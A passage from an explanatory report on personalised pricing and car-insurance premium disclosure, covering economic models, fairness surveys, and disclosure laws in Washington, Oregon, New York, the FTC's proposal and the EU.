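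If everyone would buy at a single price, personalised prices help customers in total and hurt firms, though customers who strongly prefer one product pay more. But customers can lose in total and firms can gain when the single price keeps many people out of the market. Suppose each product costs $6 to make, and a customer values one firm's product at $9 and the other's at $5. The second firm can't sell to her without a loss, so the first can charge her the full $9. As costs rise, more customers are in her position, and each firm comes to act as a monopolist. In three examples with two firms, personalised prices began to hurt customers as a group once the single price shut out about 18%, 24% or 29% of them, depending on how their valuations were spread.

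Rhodes and Zhou also considered markets where only some firms can personalise, as when an online marketplace sells its own products next to those of small merchants who know much less about the shoppers. When costs were low and nearly everyone bought, this was the worst arrangement for customers. The firm with data knew exactly how far to cut its price to win over shoppers who preferred the other product. Those shoppers ended up with something that suited them less, and the firms' combined profits rose. When costs were high, customers did better than if every firm personalised but worse than if none did. These findings depend on the assumption that the firms without data set their prices first. They still give lawmakers a reason to ask how evenly data is spread among competitors, as well as how much of it there is. In the low-cost case, Rhodes and Zhou suggest either making the firm with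 data share it or stopping it from personalising.

Competition should protect car insurance customers if they see every firm's price before choosing, as customers in these models do, because the law makes most drivers buy insurance and many firms sell it. But a driver who renews without getting another quote sees only her own insurer's price, so the insurer can treat her much as ZipRecruiter treated its customers. This is why British insurers could charge loyal customers more for years despite having many rivals.

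### Customers who choose what to reveal

So far, the firms have had the data whether customers liked it or not. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2020) examines what happens when customers choose what to prove about themselves. Suppose a monopolist has no costs, and the most each customer would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Its most profitable single price is $50.

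An all-or-nothing choice, like accepting or refusing tracking, never helps these customers. The seller charges anyone who reveals her valuation exactly that amount. Those who don't reveal theirs are mostly customers with high valuations, and the seller, knowing this, charges them at least $50. In one possible outcome, everyone reveals their valuation and the seller takes the entire gain.

Customers do better if they can prove that their valuation lies in a range. Someone who would pay up to $40 can show that her valuation is between $25 and $50. The seller's best price for that range is $25, because a higher price would lose too many sales. Customers with valuations between $12.50 and $25 pay $12.50, and so on for lower ranges. Those with valuations above $50 still pay the single price of $50, so nobody is worse off, and almost everyone with a lower valuation gains. On average, each customer's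 gain rises from $12.50 to $16.67, and the seller's profit from $25 to $33.33.

When two firms compete, a yes-or-no choice about revealing personal data is enough to benefit customers, provided they can choose separately for each firm. On the bakery street, people near one end would reveal their address only to the far bakery, which would drop its price to cost to attract them. The near bakery would know only that the customers who hadn't revealed their address lived close by, and would have to charge them less than before. People in the middle would reveal their address to both bakeries. Everybody would pay less than under uniform pricing.

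These gains are fragile. Ali and colleagues point out that the same rules allow several outcomes, some bad for customers, so somebody would have to organise who reveals what. Customers would also need a way to prove facts about themselves, and firms would have to have no other data about them.

A right to refuse tracking would do little for shoppers if refusing became expensive. In *The Source of Data Value*, Liu, Lu and Wang (2026) model an online marketplace where shoppers can refuse to share data and still buy at an anonymous price. If everyone was already buying, the shoppers who share data can leave behind a group willing to pay more, and the anonymous price can rise without creating any new sales. They find that holding the anonymous price at what it would have been without any data protects every shopper.

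### Sorting drivers by risk

Risk-based pricing differs from other personalised pricing because a customer's data indicates how much she will cost the seller. If an insurer covers 100 drivers, half of whom cost an average of $400 a year in claims and half $800, a single annual premium of $600 covers the claims exactly, leaving out expenses and profit.

Suppose an insurer charges every driver $600 for cover. Fifty drivers have expected claims of $400 each and would pay up to $550 to avoid the risk of a large bill. Another fifty have expected claims of $800 each. The low-risk drivers go without cover, so the insurer loses $10,000 on the high-risk drivers and has to raise the premium to $800. This is adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave a pool because its price is too high for them and the average cost of those who remain goes up. The low-risk drivers have lost cover that was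 worth $7,500 a year more to them than it cost to provide, and the high-risk drivers have gained nothing, since they now pay for their own claims. If the insurer can tell the groups apart, it charges $400 and $800, which leaves the low-risk drivers better off than under the single $800 premium and nobody worse off.

Competition can also break up a pool. Even if the drivers who are cheaper to insure were content to pay $600, a rival that could recognise them would offer them $450. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976) that a rival doesn't need to recognise them. It can sell a cheaper policy that leaves the customer to pay part of any loss, which appeals mainly to people who seldom have one. In their model, no single policy for everyone can last. Risky customers end up with full cover at their own high price, and safe ones with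 only partial cover. The safe customers would pay a fair price for more cover, and insurers could offer it to them if they had data on risk.

The case for pooling is stronger if the cheaper drivers would pay up to $700, or if the law requires them to buy insurance and stops every insurer from sorting them. All hundred drivers then stay insured at $600, and sorting them would only move $200 a year from each costly driver to each cheap one. The costly drivers may have done nothing to deserve that if they cost more because of where they can afford to live. Someone who doesn't yet know which group she will be in also has reason to prefer a certain $600 to an even chance of $400 or $800, for the same reason that she buys insurance at all. And if some costly drivers can't afford $800 and drive uninsured, the people they hit may bear the cost.

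Pooling is harder to defend for things that drivers control. If the costly drivers cost more because they drive twice as far, a flat $600 means an extra mile adds nothing to anyone's premium, and those who drive less pay for other people's trips. This argument supports pricing by mileage much better than pricing by credit score or postcode.

The disagreement is therefore partly about values and partly about whether safe customers leave, which researchers can check. In 1993, New York stopped health insurers from varying premiums with age, sex or health for individuals and small firms. Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared New York with Pennsylvania and Connecticut in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (2002). Coverage among small firms fell in New York, but by no more than in the other two states, and the pool didn't collapse. However, New Yorkers shifted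 towards plans that restrict the choice of doctor, which roughly fits Rothschild and Stiglitz's prediction that safe customers move to thinner cover.

Insurers can also undo part of a ban by changing what they sell. Women live longer than men on average, so when insurers price by sex, the same savings buy a woman a smaller yearly pension. Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild simulated a ban on this practice in Britain, where many retirees at the time had to turn their savings into a pension (*Redistribution by Insurance Market Regulation*, 2009). Such a ban moves money from men to women, but if insurers could offer several contracts, and men and women tended to choose different ones, the transfer could be half as large as with one standard contract.

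Neither study is about car insurance. Safe drivers can drop optional cover, but they can't legally drive without any, so banning a pricing factor probably leads fewer people to leave the car insurance market than it would a voluntary one. The ban mostly moves money between drivers. How much money moves, and to whom, depends on which permitted factors replace the banned one, as age partly does when an insurer drops credit scores.

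### What people think is fair

The public is far less divided than the economists, at least about online shops. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *Does everyone have a price?*, surveyed two representative samples of Dutch adults in 2016. They told the 1,233 people in the first sample that web shops can use visitors' data to show them different prices for the same product. More than 80% called this unfair and unacceptable to some degree, and 72% leaned towards a ban. About 65% still objected when the question described a discount instead, with almost no difference between discounts for themselves and discounts for others. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the dislike. People with higher incomes, who might expect to pay more, were if anything more tolerant.

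The second survey asked 1,202 people about fifteen specific practices. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius scored each one by taking the share who found it acceptable or very acceptable and subtracting the share who found it unacceptable or very unacceptable:

| Practice | Score |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty card holders | +32% |
| Student discount | +27% |
| Market trader who asks less of people who look poor | −22% |
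| Holiday cottages that cost more in school holidays | −25% |
| Supermarket that charges more where its rent is high | −48% |
| Airline that raises fares when a flight is nearly full | −56% |
| Hotel site that charges Apple users more | −75% |

The supermarket with the high rent is the only example in which the price follows the seller's costs, and people disliked it nearly as much as the airline example. Customers may therefore not accept a price just because they learn that it reflects cost. This is weak evidence about insurance, though, because a shop's rent has nothing to do with the individual shopper, whereas an accident record is the driver's own. The surveys didn't cover insurance, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, like Gonzaga, leave risk-based premiums out of their definition. The surveys show strong hostility to demand-based pricing, but they don't establish what the public thinks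 of risk-based pricing.

It is harder to say whether this hostility justifies a law. The case for one is that the hostility is widespread and appears to be about principle, and that a shopper who feels cheated is harmed in a way that her gain in dollars doesn't measure. But most respondents were judging something unfamiliar, since 57% said they had never come across it, and nobody told them that a majority of customers might pay less, as in Prague. Many also objected to higher cottage prices in school holidays and to fares that rise as a plane fills up, which firms have charged for decades and few governments would consider banning. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves doubt that a ban would be wise, and suggest transparency rules instead.

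Almost 80% of their respondents also wanted web shops to have to tell customers when prices differ between visitors. A duty to disclose needs less evidence to justify it than a ban does, because a customer can reasonably want to know how a shop set her price before anyone has settled whether the method harms her. But knowing this may not make her like the method. People in the Netherlands object to cottages costing more in the school holidays, even though everyone can see that they do. The loyalty card was the most popular of the fifteen practices, though shoppers can seldom see what discounts other people get.

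## What insurers already have to disclose

Most of the Dutch shoppers who disliked personalised prices wanted web shops to be required to tell customers about them. US car insurers already have similar duties, some of which go much further. An insurer gives its state regulator the formula behind its premiums, and it must notify a customer whose credit report has raised her price. In Washington State it must also explain an increase at renewal to anyone who asks in writing. Lawmakers created these duties separately, and the driver whose premium rose from $675 to $891 would get a different part of the explanation from each.

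### Rate filings

In nearly every state, car insurers must send the regulator a rate filing to change their premiums. Some regulators must approve the new rates before they take effect. Others let insurers charge the new rates immediately, but object later if they find a problem.

A filing usually contains a rating manual and the evidence for it. The manual has the base rates, a definition of each rating factor, the tables of relativities and the rules for discounts. The evidence covers recent premiums, claims and expenses, and often shows each current relativity beside the one the claims data support and the one the insurer chose. A reader can see, for example, that an insurer chose 1.50 where its data supported 1.40, but not always why. Insurers in Washington submit about a year's worth of data with a rate request, according to The News Tribune's *New rule will require insurers in WA to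 be more transparent*.

Most filings reach regulators through SERFF, an electronic system run by the NAIC, and many states let the public search it online. The driver could download her insurer's manual and multiply the numbers to arrive at $891 herself, but only if she knew which area group and credit band the insurer had put her in, which the manual doesn't show. To find out what had changed, she would also have to compare this year's manual with last year's. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA, 2023) cited these public filings as evidence that insurers in Washington were already open with customers. The filings do show how insurers set prices in general, but they are not much help to a customer trying to understand her own bill.

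Some parts of a filing are not public. The manual may include a table of credit score bands, while the formula that sorts people into those bands belongs to a vendor, which typically files it separately and asks the regulator to treat it as a trade secret. Washington law also keeps the telematics part of a filing confidential. For home insurance, the public can see even less of the information needed to judge whether premiums are reasonable. Public Citizen's *Regulating in the Dark* (2026), a campaign group's report based on a survey of insurance commissioners, concludes that basic facts about the market are inaccessible to the public and sometimes to the regulators themselves.

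California's rule is stricter. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, the public can inspect all information that insurers give the commissioner under the measure. Two of the exemptions that state agencies normally use to withhold records do not apply. State Farm tried to withhold data broken down by ZIP code as trade secrets, but the state's supreme court ruled against it in 2004. An insurer that wants to keep a pricing formula secret therefore has a reason not to use it in California.

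Proposition 103 also gives people a reason to read the filings, because anyone may challenge a proposed rate and recover the cost from the insurer if they make a substantial contribution. Elsewhere, regulators and rival insurers do most of the reading. In February 2026, California's commissioner, Ricardo Lara, released new rules for these challenges, which he said would make the process more transparent and efficient and ensure that the money paid to challengers served the public (Insurance Journal, *California Insurance Commissioner Unveils Intervenor Reform Regulations*, 2026). At the time, he was also trying to persuade home insurers to return to riskier parts of the state.

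### Notices about credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, covers reports that outside agencies compile about people, such as credit histories and records of claims with previous insurers. An insurer that uses such a report to refuse or cancel cover, charge more or offer worse terms has taken an "adverse action" and must notify the customer. This rule doesn't apply when the insurer relies on its own records. For example, if it paid for repairs after a driver's accident, it could raise her premium because of that accident without sending this notice.

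"Charging more" needs a point of comparison, which isn't obvious for a new customer. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer's premium counts as an increase if it is higher than it would have been had the insurer ignored her credit report. It doesn't count as an increase merely because somebody with better credit would have paid less.

Suppose the driver's insurer uses a relativity of 1.25 when it doesn't consider an applicant's credit. When she first applied, with middling credit, she also got 1.25, so the insurer didn't have to send her a notice even though she paid 25% more than a customer with excellent credit. After the first policy, the comparison is with her previous price. The move from 1.25 to 1.50 would trigger a notice, but she could then stay at 1.50 for ten years without getting another. The court rejected a comparison with the best available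 price partly because nearly every customer would then get a notice, and people would learn to ignore the notices.

The notice has to give the name and contact details of the agency that supplied the report, and state that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it. It must also state that the customer can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and can dispute anything inaccurate. The federal law doesn't generally require the insurer to explain its price. Since 2011, firms that use a credit score have had to disclose the score and up to four things that lowered it, or five if recent applications for credit were among them. But the law defines a credit score as a prediction of how someone will behave as a borrower, and an insurance score predicts claims, so insurers have grounds to argue that this requirement doesn't apply to them.

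State law fills much of the gap. Many states have adopted some version of a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers. It requires the insurer to describe up to four of the main factors behind the decision, and a phrase like "poor credit history" isn't enough. The insurer might tell a driver that she had recently opened several accounts or was close to the limit on a card.

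Those reasons explain her score but not the price. She would not learn how much her credit had added to the premium, or that her area had become more expensive too. The right to the report is still valuable, because neither a rate filing nor Washington's rule gives her a copy of the data about her.

### Washington's rule on premium increases

Washington's rule grew out of a dispute over insurers' use of credit scoring. In March 2021 the state's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, issued an emergency order that stopped the practice, a year before a longer ban that a court later overturned. Premiums changed across the market, and insurers sent out notices. Between February 2021 and January 2022 the commissioner's staff received more than 5,000 inquiries and complaints about credit scoring and unexplained premiums, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Concise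 Explanatory Statement* (2023). About 240 were formal complaints.

When staff followed up, they found insurers blaming the ban for increases that had other causes. One insurer attributed a 28% rise in a home premium entirely to the ban, which accounted for 7.5% of the increase. Another blamed the ban for all of a $554 increase, although $272 came from the insurer's own rate revision, $142 from a car the customer had added and $138 from her switch to monthly payments. Some insurers gave no reason. A driver whose premium had gone up by 39% was told that insurers look at thousands of things, and then that nobody at any level of the company had access to the answer. Some insurers later told the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner that they couldn't identify the causes of their own increases.

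APCIA fairly objected that the office never compared the complaints with the total number of policies. The office also chose the examples, and they come from a year in which a single order had changed many premiums at once. The examples therefore can't show how often insurers get explanations wrong. But several insurers did produce a correct breakdown once a regulator insisted, sometimes at the second or third attempt, which makes it harder to argue that no insurer can.

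The rule, adopted in June 2023, covers car and home insurance but applies only when a policy renews. Since June 2024, a customer whose premium has gone up can write to her insurer and get a "reasonable explanation" within 20 days. The explanation must give enough information, in understandable terms, for an average policyholder to work out the basic nature of the increase. The first page of the renewal notice must mention this right.

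The original rule would have moved straight from there to automatic notices in June 2027, but an amendment changed the timetable and added a step in between. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Premium change transparency* (2026) contains the text proposed in May 2026. The office adopted the amendment on 2 July, according to *Premium Change Transparency (R 2024-07)* (2026), a bulletin from PIA Western Alliance, an association of insurance agents.

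From March 2027, insurers will have to name, on request, up to three "primary factors" behind a premium increase, but they won't have to give an amount for any of them. From January 2029, they will have to send a notice automatically to every customer whose renewal premium rises by 10% or more, at least 20 days before the new policy starts. Customers with smaller increases will be able to ask for the same notice.

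The list of primary factors includes location, driving record, mileage, claims, lost discounts, credit history, age, gender, marital status and occupation. It also includes changes to the insurer's rates and "premium capping", which spreads a large increase over several renewals. A capped customer can therefore pay more this year because of something that changed two years ago. Insurers can choose whether to disclose factors that aren't on the list.

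### What the driver would be told

Suppose the driver lives in Washington. Her premium has risen by 32%, partly because of her area and partly because of her credit.

| Duty | What triggers it | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Credit notice, now | Her credit report raises the price | What lowered her score, and how to get the report |
| Washington rule, now | She writes to ask | The basic nature of the increase, in whatever detail the insurer considers reasonable |
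| Washington rule, from March 2027 | She writes to ask | That location and credit history were the main factors |
| Washington rule, from January 2029 | The 32% increase | The same factors, with the percentage or dollar change |

The last entry is ambiguous. The insurer must include "the percentage or dollar change occurring to the policyholder's premium", and APCIA asked in 2023 whether that meant the whole premium or each factor separately. The amendment kept the phrase. The second reading is more likely, because the model notice already begins with the old and new totals. Under that reading, the insurer would have to decide how to divide the $216 between area and credit, because the rule doesn't specify a method. An insurer may estimate the dollar amounts if it explains how accurate the estimates are.

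Her notice might not mention "location". If her area relativity rose because the insurer revised its tables, the insurer could list the cause as a rate change, which is also a primary factor. That would be accurate, and arguably more useful to her, since she hasn't moved. But an insurer could describe a great many increases as rate changes, and only the explanation required with each factor protects policyholders from an uninformative notice.

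The rule also has exemptions, listed in the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Premium Change Transparency* (2023). Insurers don't have to disclose how a credit scoring model works, their trade secrets, or the criteria a group of companies uses to decide which of them will insure a customer. They may still have to disclose the results of these methods for that customer. The driver would therefore learn that her credit history had raised the premium, but not how the insurer calculated her score.

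The exemption for telematics is wider and covers any part of the price that depends on recorded driving. If her insurer also added 10% for hard braking, she would pay $980.10, and the insurer would not have to explain the extra $89.10. This gap is odd because drivers can change their braking more easily than their address or credit history. Some insurers show drivers a score in an app, but the rule doesn't require it.

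The list of primary factors also omits a customer's readiness to shop around. However, the amendment requires insurers to give "the actual reasons" for an increase. A regulator could cite this requirement against an insurer that hid a demand adjustment inside another factor, but would first have to discover the adjustment.

### Cost, detail and delay

In October 2024, five months after customers gained the right to ask, Kreidler proposed postponing the automatic notices. He wanted data on how the first phase was working and time to study the technical problems. In a joint statement quoted in Gangcuangco's *Insurers welcome timeline change to premium transparency rule in Washington*, three trade associations put the industry's costs at tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. They also objected that insurers would have to send factor-by-factor figures to people who hadn't asked for them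 and might not be able to act on them.

The Consumer Federation of America called the cost figures greatly exaggerated and expected compliance to be manageable. In its letter, *Proposed Delay of Phase Two of Washington State's Premium Change Transparency Rule* (2024), it noted that a 2029 start would come more than seven years after the rule's first notice. Neither side published any calculations. The office's own published estimate covered the time insurance agents would spend answering customers' questions. It assumed 60 customers per agency, at half an hour each and $40.65 an hour, for a total of $1,219.50 per agency. That excludes insurers' computer systems, which would probably account for most of the cost.

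Insurers increasingly put customers into risk tiers that combine several facts, and commenters raised the serious objection with the office that these facts were nearly impossible to separate again. An insurer with relativity tables can split an increase between factors with simple arithmetic if it has kept both years' relativities for each customer. An insurer whose system stores only the finished premium, or that buys a combined score from a vendor, has more work to do. The rule allows insurers to name a combined variable as the cause, as long as they explain the increase it produced.

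Insurers still have to do this work under the amendment. To name the three main factors in 2027, an insurer needs at least a rough amount for each factor so it can tell which ones added the most. Leaving the amounts out of the letter does spare insurers from having to defend a particular number, since the order of the factors will often be the same whichever method they use. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Premium Change Transparency* (2025), a draft for comment, already contained this weaker requirement by November 2025.

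Insurers' other main complaint is that customers would get too much detail. Kenton Brine, president of the Northwest Insurance Council, said that the average policyholder doesn't want a 13-page analysis of an algorithm that cost millions to produce, according to PIA Western Alliance. Nobody had proposed sending one, and it would fail the rule's requirement that an average policyholder be able to understand the explanation. Without the rule, though, insurers have given customers answers like that. One customer in the office's file asked about a 16% increase and eventually received large tables that were hard to read.

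Limiting the notice to three factors deals with that problem but makes the explanation less complete. In another case from the file, a home insurer blamed a $511 increase on the credit ban. Staff found that $242 came from the customer's loss history, $116 from a lost discount and $35 from a related change in how many years the losses counted for. Most people would probably accept a notice limited to those three factors, which would have explained $393, or 77% of the increase, and left out a few smaller changes worth $118.

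APCIA also warned that the rule would delay approval of new rates by giving the regulator more to review, as Insurance Journal reported in 2023. The amendment weakens this objection because it removed the original requirement that insurers file their notices with the office.

### How many customers ask

The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner collected the figures needed to judge the first phase. Its *Premium Change Transparency Survey* asked each insurer how many policies renewed each month from June 2024 to February 2025, how many of those premiums rose, and how many customers requested an explanation. It also asked for samples of the explanations and an estimate of what the automatic notices would cost. The proposal to postpone the notices cites these data as grounds for the delay but gives none of the numbers.

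Kreidler said in 2024 that the rule was "helping people get clear answers", but he gave no figures, and the first phase had been running for only five months. The best clue to how well the rule is working is a change to the notice about the right to an explanation. The original wording, in bold type, told customers that they could "request an explanation by contacting their insurer in writing" and referred them to a chapter of the state's administrative code. Since November 2026 insurers have had to use a notice that begins "Did my premium go up?", says that an email is enough and gives an address to send it to. The office may have concluded that few people were asking, or that those who tried found it difficult, but without the survey results both explanations are guesses.

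### Oregon and other states

Oregon passed a similar law in 2025. The Oregon Department of Consumer and Business Services' *Rulemaking for HB 2563 (2025) Insurance Premium Increase Notices* (2026), in force since April 2026, requires insurers to explain one to four factors, but only to customers who ask in writing. Each factor must account for more than 2% of the premium and be among the four with the largest effect in dollars. If no factor exceeds 2%, the insurer must explain everything specific to the customer that contributed.

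Oregon forbids insurers to raise a premium at renewal because of credit, so the driver's credit relativity there would stay at 1.25 and her premium would rise by $67.50, from $675 to $742.50, entirely because of her area. In *Draft proposed rules implementing HB 2563* (2025), the trade groups APCIA, NAMIC and NWIC asked for the threshold for a significant factor to be 10% instead of 2%. Her increase is exactly 10%, and a factor must exceed the threshold, so under their proposal her area would not have counted as significant and she would have received the more general explanation. The groups also reported one insurer's worry that variables are now so interconnected that a change in one affects the others.

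Oregon will also produce the numbers that Washington hasn't published. By the end of April 2028, and every second year after that, insurers must report by ZIP code how many renewal offers came with an increase, how many customers asked why, and how large each of those customers' increases was. In *Draft V6 proposed rules implementing HB 2563* (2025), the trade groups APCIA, NAMIC and NWIC proposed counting only the policies that customers renewed and dropping the size of the increases. They argued that people turn down offers for many reasons unrelated to price. But counting only renewals would have left out customers who read the explanation and switched to a cheaper insurer, who are among the people the law is meant to help. Oregon rejected both changes.

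Insurers had warned of a patchwork of state rules, and Washington and Oregon have now set different limits on the number of factors and different triggers for disclosure. The differences are modest so far. One insurer said in its comments on Oregon's draft that it hoped to use a form similar to the one it already sent in Washington.

At the national level, an NAIC working group wrote guidance on such notices in 2024. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, one of the trade groups in Oregon, suggested that a fixed example of how rating factors work would serve customers as well as an individual explanation. The NAIC's *Synopsis of General Comments from Comment Letters Received* (2024) records the working group's reply that such an example would not show a customer what had happened to her own rate. The Florida Legislature's *HB 767* (2026), as filed, would instead give policyholders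 a "rate transparency report" listing any change in the insured value of their property and the address of a public website on rate filings. Policyholders who consulted the filings would face the same difficulty as the driver with the rating manual.

### Life and health insurance in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. This classification doesn't cover car or home insurance, so it wouldn't help the driver.

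An insurer that uses a high-risk system will have to tell customers so and, before putting it into use, assess its effects on their fundamental rights. The Act also entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't require the insurer to rank the factors or give any amounts, so the explanation might go further than Washington's list of factors or might contain only generalities.

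The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, it may be unclear which insurers they cover. A boosted model built from a thousand decision trees is plainly an AI system, but a table of relativities (price multipliers) from a generalised linear model might not be. If two life insurers raised a customer's premium by the same amount for the same reason, only one of them might have to explain it to her.

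## Disclosure rules for other personalised prices

An insurer that raises a driver's premium because of her credit report has to notify her, but until recently a shop didn't have to tell her if it charged her more for milk because she has three children. Lawmakers have started to require disclosure, but they disagree about how much. New York requires one fixed sentence beside the price. The FTC wants firms to also disclose the basis of the price and the types of data used. European Union law combines a short notice with a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Most of these rules exclude car insurers.

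### New York's label

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. A firm that uses an algorithm to personalise a price must display this sentence at or near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The label had begun to appear on food delivery apps by March 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide to the Act, *Your Data, Your Price* (2026).

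The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) are broad. An algorithm is any automated computation that follows a set of rules, which would include a spreadsheet. Personal data is anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular customer or device. The Act doesn't require a label when a ride-hailing firm uses the pick-up and drop-off points to calculate a fare, or when a subscriber is offered less than their contract price. Otherwise, it doesn't distinguish discounts from increases. If a clothes shop's software takes 10% off for a lapsed customer and adds 10% for a loyal one, both see the same label, and neither can tell from it whether to buy quickly or look elsewhere.

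Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. She must first send the firm a letter listing the violations and setting a deadline to fix them, and she can go to court only if the violations continue after the deadline. The court can then impose a penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. A firm that omits the label therefore risks little until the letter arrives. The attorney general also has to find out about the omission. She can act on reports from customers, but a customer who sees no label has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

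The Act exempts any firm subject to New York's insurance law, along with banks and many other financial firms. The exemption covers all of a firm's prices, not just those based on risk, so a car insurer doesn't have to label a price, even one it raised because it expected the customer to renew anyway.

### The FTC's proposal

The FTC proposed in August 2026 that firms disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data they used. In the FTC's example, it would probably be enough for a retailer to tell a customer that her price depends on her willingness to pay, which it estimated from her earlier purchases through the same account. A notice that she was getting a "specially selected" price would probably mislead her, because it leaves out too much.

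The sentence New York requires gives neither the basis nor the types of data, so it probably falls short of this standard too. A retailer could comply with the New York Act and still be deceiving its customers in the FTC's view.

The proposal sets out how the FTC would apply the existing federal prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices to personalised pricing, because Congress hasn't given the agency the power to ban such pricing outright. The commissioners voted 2–0 to ask for comments, with a 30-day period starting when the text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (FTC press release). Even a final version would not be binding, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a firm had broken an existing law.

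The agency would need evidence for that and has begun to request it. In October it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to answer questions about how they use personal data in pricing (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Unlike the 2024 orders, which went to companies that sell pricing tools, these went to firms that set prices for the public.

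Insurance falls outside the proposed duty, which applies only where customers reasonably expect a price not to vary with their data. The FTC considers that insurance and credit prices "necessarily" vary from person to person. A 1945 federal law, the McCarran–Ferguson Act, also leaves most insurance regulation to the states.

### Notice and explanation in the European Union

Since May 2022, an amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive has required EU traders to tell customers who buy online or by phone if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. Traders can choose their own wording and don't have to give reasons or name any data, so EU shoppers may learn no more than shoppers in New York. The duty doesn't cover ordinary purchases in a physical shop, or prices that change with demand for everyone.

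The directive originally excluded financial services, including insurance. A later amendment extended the notice to financial services sold at a distance from June 2026, but this extension doesn't apply where another EU law has its own rules on what customers must be told before buying. The EU's directive on insurance sales has such rules, and they don't mention personalised prices, so car insurers probably still don't have to give the notice.

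The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires more disclosure, but for fewer prices. It covers fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. That person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". European data protection authorities have advised that a personalised price can qualify, for example when it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a service. Adding a few cents to the price of a carton of milk would not qualify. A car insurance quote is more likely to, since people can't legally drive without cover and the GDPR doesn't exempt insurers. An insurer could still avoid the duty if an employee really reviewed each price.

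In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she might not be able to pay. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet, which ran the check, had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested the company could instead tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

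This is a counterfactual explanation. If the driver whose premium rose to $891 lived in the EU, she might learn that she would have paid $742.50 had her credit stayed in last year's band. That is more useful than the list of factors that Washington State will require insurers to give from 2027. But she would get the explanation only if she asked for it, and she would have to know or suspect that a computer had made the decision.

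Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's in that case to decide what the customer may see. The court also found that an Austrian rule that normally settled the matter in the company's favour conflicted with the GDPR.

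| Rule | What a customer learns | When it applies | Car insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Act | An algorithm set the price using her data | Beside each personalised price | Exempt |
| FTC proposal | The fact, the basis and the types of data | Where customers expect one price for all | Outside the proposed duty |
| EU consumer notice | Automated personalisation of the price | Before an online or phone purchase | Probably not covered |
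| GDPR | How her data led to the result | On request, after a fully automated decision with significant effects | Covered |

### Whether silence deceives

The FTC bases its proposal first on deception. Customers reasonably expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, and a seller that personalises the price without saying so leaves them with that mistaken belief. The mistake costs them money because they could have avoided a higher price by browsing privately, going to another retailer or not buying. If this is true, the seller's silence misleads customers much as a false statement would.

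Prices in Target's app went up when shoppers were inside a Target store, according to the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). A shopper who had checked a price from the car park would have expected the same one in the aisle, and could have bought at the lower price had she known it would rise. Smalley reported that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit that several Californian district attorneys brought over the practice.

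The argument's reach depends on what customers expect, which the FTC mostly asserts without measuring. The Dutch survey gives the FTC some support, since most respondents had never come across personalised prices online. But if most online shops personalise prices and customers get used to it, a shop that doesn't disclose the practice no longer misleads anyone. The argument would then protect customers least where personalised pricing is most common. Labels could speed up that change in expectations, since people who see New York's sentence on every delivery order will presumably stop expecting one price for all.

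The mistake costs only some customers money. In the ZipRecruiter simulation, most customers' personalised prices were lower than the most profitable single price. Not knowing about the personalisation wouldn't have cost them anything, and they might have paid more if they had hidden their data. A customer can work out which group she is in only if she knows the basis of her price, and this is the best reason to require more than a label. New York's label wouldn't correct the mistake in the FTC's example, where a shopper assumes her price is a loyalty discount but the retailer has raised it because of her income.

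The argument fails for car insurance. An insurer that says nothing about personalisation doesn't mislead a driver into believing that everyone pays the same, because she has answered twenty questions about herself to get a quote and doesn't expect to pay the same as her neighbour.

The FTC's second argument is that hiding the factors behind a price can be unfair even if the customer isn't mistaken about anything. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes customers a substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. A higher price can be such an injury. A customer who doesn't know what raised it may be unable to avoid it, because she can't correct a wrong record, change the behaviour that counted against her or stop the firm collecting the data. The firm could disclose the factors and still keep whatever benefits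 personalised pricing brings. In support, the FTC cites state insurance rules, including Washington's, and existing notices about credit reports.

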